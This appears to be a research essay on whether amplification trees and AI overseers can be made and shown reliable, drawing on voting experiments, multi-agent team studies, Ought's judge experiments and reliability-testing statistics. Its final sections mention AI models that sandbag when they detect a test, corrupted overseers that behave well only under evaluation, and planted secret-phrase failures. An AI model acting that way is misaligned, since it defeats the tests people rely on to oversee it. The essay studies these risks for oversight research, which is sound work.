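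A smaller experiment in the same paper is more like a deliberation tree. Agents had to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. One agent proposed how to split the problem into two simpler problems and how to combine the results, and each part was then split in the same way, down to a fixed depth of five. Other agents voted on the proposed splits, the answers at the bottom and the combined results, so faulty splits as well as faulty answers could be voted down. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required to win, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. Multiplication is well suited to this method because the rules for splitting it are well known and each problem has one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues call these results preliminary.

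*The Six Sigma Agent*, from the company Lyzr, describes a similar combination of small steps and voting for business tasks. It uses models from several companies, which should make shared errors less common. By its calculation, five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority 0.11% of the time, and adding as many as eight more agents when the vote is close lowers the rate to 3.4 in a million, a target borrowed from manufacturing. The paper's claimed 14,700-fold improvement in reliability is 5% divided by 3.4 in a million. These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a tenth of the errors were shared, no number of agents could lower the rate below 0.5%, and the improvement would be at most tenfold.

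### Teams that split work without voting

Most teams of AI agents divide a task up instead of repeating it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, fixing software and planning in the game Minecraft. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave the single agent and each team the same total budget for thinking.

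In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A *centralised* team has a coordinator who assigns work and checks the results, much as an overseer does with her copies. In a *decentralised* team, all the agents talk to each other, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and direct conversation between agents. The third column below is calculated from the average success rates.

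| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures compared with a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work arises when coordination between agents goes wrong, based on the text that the agents produced. The factor of 17.2 for independent teams can't be a ratio of failure rates, because a single agent already fails 53% of the time and nothing could fail even twice as often. When Kim and colleagues compare failure rates directly, they find a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the estimate in the last column didn't help to predict how well a team performs once they had accounted for other properties of the team.

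A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives teams the same εN limit as deliberation trees, so n agents with separate subtasks fail at most n times as often as one. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so a factor of 17.2 couldn't be a ratio of failure rates in that model either.

The paper's direct count of factual errors suggests that a coordinator catches far fewer than the three quarters of her team's errors that the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 might imply. Teams whose agents checked each other's work, with or without a coordinator, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where many of the answers are numbers that a second agent can check. Coordinators were best at catching omissions. Agents working alone left out something they had already established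 in 16% to 25% of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8%.

The results varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, a centralised team succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%. One agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, a centralised team 28% and an independent team 17%. To make a wall out of diorite, a player looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and describing them used up part of the budget.

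Christiano expected voting to take up thinking time in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They estimated that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little to reason well. MAKER had no fixed budget, so it could use as many votes as necessary.

None of these teams tests redundancy in von Neumann's sense. The independent team comes closest because its agents often do the same work, but no step compares their answers. Its poor results reflect duplicated work without a majority gate, so they don't show that voting fails.

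A coordinator can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim in a team of agents like an infection. Each round, an agent picks up the claim from each infected neighbour at a rate β and drops it at a rate δ. Early on, the claim spreads if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is a number that measures how densely the agents are connected. For three agents who all talk to each other, ρ is 2. If each of them has a 10% chance per round of adopting a colleague's mistake, they have to correct mistakes more than 20% of the time for the mistake to die out. The model closely matched how errors spread in several kinds of team, and errors took over fastest where the agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub.

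Kim and colleagues' centralised teams did better than this would suggest, probably because the coordinator checked the work before using it. A false claim that the coordinator accepts spreads to everyone, so rejecting it protects the whole team. In a deliberation tree, false claims risk spreading this way mainly when copies discuss their proposals before a vote, because messages then travel back and forth, whereas ordinary answers only travel upwards.

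### What gets lost between levels

An answer can also be incomplete without containing anything false, and He measured how often agents leave out what they have found. In 550 searches that returned one result, the agent's next message mentioned that result 57% of the time. To check that the matches weren't coincidences, He compared the results with messages from unrelated searches, and only about 0.1% matched. When a search returned between five and about forty results, the agent mentioned roughly a third of them, however many there were.

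Agents are also less likely to use a finding when they have already seen a lot of other material. A study by He followed nearly 100,000 web pages that agents came across during 600 research tasks. Among pages with a similar number of later chances to be used (six to twelve), agents used 11% of those they came across after seeing 5 to 15 others, and 3% of those they came across after seeing more than 250. Trees let each agent read less, but every level has to summarise what it received, and in He's model the total loss from crowding is the same whether one agent reads everything or many agents each read a little.

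If N findings exist and k tiers of agents handle them, the number that reaches the final answer is

0.571^k × 0.939^(k−1) × N^0.66.

A single agent that reads everything counts as one tier. The first factor is the loss in each summary, the second is the share of instructions that the agent below understands, and the third is the effect of crowding. When there are four times as many findings, only 2.5 times as many reach the end.

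He weighs these losses against the risk to the root agent. Its context lasts for the whole task, so any false item it reads stays there. In a tree with k tiers, the root reads only N^(1/k) items. The table applies the model to 10,000 findings, each with a 2% chance of being wrong.

| Tiers | Findings that reach the answer | Items the root reads | Chance that none of those items is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
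| 1 | 249 | 10,000 | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 134 | 100 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 22 | 65% |
| 4 | 38 | 10 | 82% |

He multiplies the second and fourth columns to find the best depth, which is three tiers here. Larger tasks need only a few more tiers, and the best tree for 10¹⁶ findings has nine. The advantage of depth depends on keeping errors out of the summaries.

The measurements also come from something simpler than a tree. The 57% describes what one agent carries from a search into its own next message, and nobody has shown that a helper's report to a coordinator loses findings at the same rate. In a separate set of 7,244 sessions with coding agents, only 563 involved any delegation, and no helper delegated further. The rows for three and four tiers therefore extrapolate beyond those sessions. The work is a single-author preprint.

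In those sessions, the coding agents also tended to delegate in the opening rounds or not at all. Each doubling of the material they had gathered lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%. To design the tree, Christiano's overseers would have to be better than these agents at judging when a question needs splitting.

Redundancy could recover lost findings, but a majority vote would barely help. Suppose that three copies read the same search result and each independently mentions a given finding 57% of the time. The finding survives 61% of the time if two mentions are required and 92% of the time if one is enough. Accepting a single mention also lets through every false claim that any copy makes, so a tree meant to give complete answers has to combine its copies in the opposite way from a tree meant to exclude corrupted ones.

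### People who judge one step at a time

Christiano's overseers were originally people, and the research organisation Ought tested whether people can work this way. It reported its results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to show whether amplification and debate are viable. At first, participants split up tasks and solved the parts. Ought later switched to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. In an update on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described more than 60 participants who together worked over 150 hours a week.

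In the 2020 experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that counted against it. The judges hadn't read the review, and each judgement covered a single step of the argument. Some judges saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true.

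Ought used 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. An average of 7.5 people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Judges who saw the claim without evidence did no better than chance. When judges saw evidence, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

| A step passes if | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
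|---|---|---|
| Nearly every judge puts it above 23% | 1 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| About three quarters of judges put it above 50% | 9 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
| At least half of judges put it above 75% | 4 of 25 | 18 of 24 |

The first rule did best, classifying 69% of claims correctly, but Ought chose it after seeing the data. Unlike a majority vote, it comes close to giving every judge a veto. This worked better because the judges shared a tendency to believe what they read, and a veto let one sceptic stop a false claim. On most steps, the judges' average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false, so averaging more judges of this kind would not have removed the bias.

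Vetoes don't scale well, though. Each argument received about 32 judgements, and 58% of the true claims failed under the first rule. If the vetoes were independent, a veto rate of just under 3% per judgement would be enough to explain this. At that rate, a true claim whose argument received ten times as many judgements would pass only about once in 6,000 attempts. A larger tree would need a rule that tolerates a few mistaken sceptics without letting a credulous majority pass false claims, and these 49 arguments don't show what that rule would be.

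Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the second rule and found that in eight of them, judges had overlooked that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotes supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are older, and mentions that one has graduated from college, but these hints were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Someone who had read the whole review would have known at once that the claim was false, and this is the loss that Wei Dai feared in his translation example.

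True claims failed for related reasons. Half of the twelve that Ought rejected rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph describing a film's scenes to convey that it is good, without saying so in any single sentence. The experts, who had read the whole text, were often at fault too. In eight of the twelve cases, a badly chosen claim or a badly built argument contributed to the failure, a design fault that better judges couldn't have repaired.

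The experiment was exploratory, and Ought listed its flaws. Each claim and its argument came from the same expert, an employee who knew the study's purpose. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought asked them to report this and excluded the affected judgements. Ought also tested simpler arguments, which gave judges only the main claim and a few quotes, without subclaims. Judges classified 65% of claims correctly with the simpler arguments and 69% with the full ones, even though some judges of the full arguments had more text to read. Ought hoped that five-level arguments would work better than two-level ones, but its results couldn't establish that two levels were better than one.

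## Can anyone check that overseers are below the threshold?

Ought's judges made so many mistakes that 49 arguments were enough to reveal them. An overseer good enough for a large tree would make very few mistakes, and confirming a lower error rate takes more trials.

Suppose an overseer answers n independent test questions without a failure. If her error rate is ε, the chance of this is (1−ε)^n, or about e^(−εn). It drops to 5% when εn is about 3, so a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that

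ε < 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above 3%.

Without voting, the six-level tree of 1,111,111 calls needs an error rate of about nine in a billion to keep its total failure rate at 1%. Showing that an overseer is this reliable takes about 330 million trials without an error. Running the whole tree 300 times and getting a correct final answer every time would take about as many calls and give the same assurance about the tree, because 3/300 is 1%.

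An overseer has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One who fails exactly nine times in a billion would get through 330 million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, while one ten times as reliable would do so 74% of the time. After a single failure, the test would need about 520 million trials in total to support the same claim.

3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. An overseer who completes 300,000 trials without an error has an error rate below one in 100,000. At exactly that rate, the six-level tree would fail more than 99.99% of the time, but her true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits can mislead when used in further calculations, and they recommend including whatever else one knows about the rate. That helps an engineer whose parts resemble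 others with long service records, but overseers in deliberation trees have no such record.

### Testing the vote

Voting makes the required error rate much easier to demonstrate. The table uses the designs discussed earlier for the six-level tree, with failures assumed to be independent.

| Voting | Error rate per call | Failure of the tree | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 in a billion | 1% | 330 million |
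| At level 3 only | 1 in a million | 0.38% | 3 million |
| At every level | 1 in a thousand | 0.1% | 3,000 |

A small team could run 3,000 trials by hand, but it would also have to show that the vote works. With ten subquestions, the vote works only if a corrupted copy wins fewer than one in 30 votes against two good ones. Testers can plant bad proposals instead of waiting for a rare failure. If the good copies win 90 such votes in a row, the corrupted copy's chance of winning is below one in 30 with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only if the planted proposals are as persuasive as the ones a corrupted copy would write.

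Independence is harder to test, because nobody can plant a blind spot that nobody has noticed. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a formula for how often two programs fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a copy of the overseer fails on a given question. For two copies of the same overseer, their formula becomes

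P(both fail) = ε² + the variance of θ.

The overseer in an earlier example is wrong 90% of the time on one question in a hundred, but only 1% of the time on average. Two copies of her fail together 0.81% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. A tester could discover this by putting every question to two copies and counting how often both fail.

When shared failures are rare, this test needs as many questions as the one that voting was supposed to avoid. If one question that every copy gets wrong is enough to spoil the result, such questions must be rarer than about nine in a billion. Confirming that again takes 330 million questions, each put to more than one copy.

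Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this argument at NASA. They considered three versions of a control program that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same run in about one hour out of 100 million. If their failures aren't independent, the chance of this happening in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

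In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

### The limits of reliability testing

Developers of life-critical systems usually aim for a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over one to ten hours of operation. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years. They concluded that testing can't establish such rates, whether or not the system uses voting.

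Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, 17 fixes would bring it to about one failure in a billion hours, at one input a minute. But finding the last of those faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at 1,000 a minute. Training an overseer to resist each attack that testers discover would have the same problem, because each attack would take longer to find than the one before.

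A trained overseer is easier to test in one respect. Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so a large company could easily make 330 million test calls. Judging the answers is the difficult part. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can give credible evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Even this requires that test cases come up exactly as often as in real use and that the method of judging the outputs is sound.

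British safety assessors also set a *claim limit*, a failure rate below which they won't accept any claim, because doubts about a system's basic requirements never disappear. For faults common to all parts of a nuclear safety system, the recommended limit is one in 100,000. If one question in 100,000 made every copy of an overseer fail, the six-level tree would almost certainly contain such a question.

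A second safety system that might be perfect can support a stronger claim. The Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can each shut down the reactor, one with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler one without software. Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when needed, and p_B the chance that the simple one contains any design fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby prove that, given these two numbers, both systems fail together with probability at most

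p_A × p_B.

This doesn't require the two systems to fail independently. They then add an allowance for causes of failure common to both, such as a mistaken safety requirement. A proof checker could replace the simple system wherever a tree produces formal proofs. But nobody could plausibly claim that a person's judgement about bus routes might be perfect.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a smaller test. They measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test question, even if it usually refuses. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular pattern as questions are added, so the researchers extend that pattern to larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

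If this worked for overseers, testers could use far fewer questions. But the forecasts underestimated the risk of the worst question about a third of the time. The method also needs many answers to each question, or access to the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't suit human overseers. And if a model is reliable on every question except those containing one "magic phrase", a test without the phrase may not reveal the failures.

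### Searching for attacks by hand

Christiano estimated how much work it would take to look for attacks on a human overseer. Someone who wrote a new question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. Checking by hand the 100 million random questions he felt fairly safe about would take 500 person-years.

He expected the search to take less work in practice. One attempt at generating questions can produce many, and the overseer needs to see only those that look like possible attacks. He also suspected that people who tried even a little to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would reduce 500 person-years to between six person-months and 50 person-years. Developers could combine the search with collecting training data, and if they found an attack, they could probably strengthen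 the overseer against it.

If 100 million random questions contained no attack, the rate of attacks would be below three in 100 million. A six-level tree that asked equally random questions would then encounter an attack at most 3.3% of the time. Checking 10³⁰ questions, the number he didn't feel safe about, would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years by hand, and cutting that a thousandfold would make no practical difference. For attacks that rare, he has to rely on security amplification.

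A failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the searchers are better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how often a search would succeed against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers in an ordinary test for harms that occur once in a thousand prompts. If both rates are 90%, a failed search provides no evidence. Testers could estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by training a model to fail on a secret phrase and asking the searchers to find the phrase, though an overseer's natural weaknesses might be harder to find.

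### Who marks the answers?

Every test described so far needs a person or program to recognise failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a procedure for certifying that a system is safe to release, and the procedure requires a function that determines whether an output contains a failure. If the checker detects only half of an overseer's failures, the test has to be twice as long. Running more trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the checker always misses.

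Irving's debate protocol lets one debater overrule human answers on a fraction ε of questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions that matter have no known true answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving first suggested using more resources to check overseers. In some cases, a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers to compare with the overseers' answers. If the two sets of answers agreed on all 300 questions in a random sample, the rate of disagreement would be below 1%. But the disagreement rate doesn't include mistakes that both make. If the whole field of linguistics is wrong about a concept, as in Dai's earlier example, a team of linguists will confirm the overseer's error.

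More time may not help either, since Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple form of oversight. They suggest that people probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. An expert team that did this while checking an AI overseer would agree with it on the questions where its errors are hardest to see.

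Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this wasn't a great option, but expected developers to have to set many safety parameters this way. This approach gives the largest safety margin that still leaves the protocol useful, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If the protocol stops being useful above 1% and people are wrong on 2% of questions, developers would set ε just under 1% and have no sign that it was too small.

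UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, treats systematic human error as an open problem. It assumes that people could in theory know the quality of an AI's output, even if they can't tell at the time. This is true of a forecast of a tram line's construction cost, which anyone can check once the line is open, but less clearly true of judgements about what evidence proves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that developers can't directly evaluate performance on the hardest research tasks, so they would have to predict it from how a model does on other tasks.

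### Questions that only a tree asks

Irving's distinction between ordinary questions and the ones that debates produce also matters for testing a tree. Suppose an overseer answers 330 million ordinary questions without a failure, and one in 10,000 of them is about how two parts of a plan interact. She has answered only 33,000 such questions, so her error rate on them could be as high as nine in 100,000. If a tenth of the questions in a six-level tree are of this type, the tree asks about 111,000 of them, and the test does not rule out an average of ten failures per tree.

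Testers can avoid this mismatch by drawing their sample from questions in real trees. They would have to repeat the test after each round of distillation, because a new model may split questions differently. The sample would also have to cover the tasks that users will bring later, but an attacker can choose a task because nobody has tested anything like it.

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Roger Dearnaley objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their errors in a particular direction. A test with fresh participants and harmless questions would miss these effects. Trained overseers are also hard to test because AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, as Kaur points out. A corrupted overseer could instead answer well only during the test, whereas von Neumann's gates fail as often in a test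 as in use.
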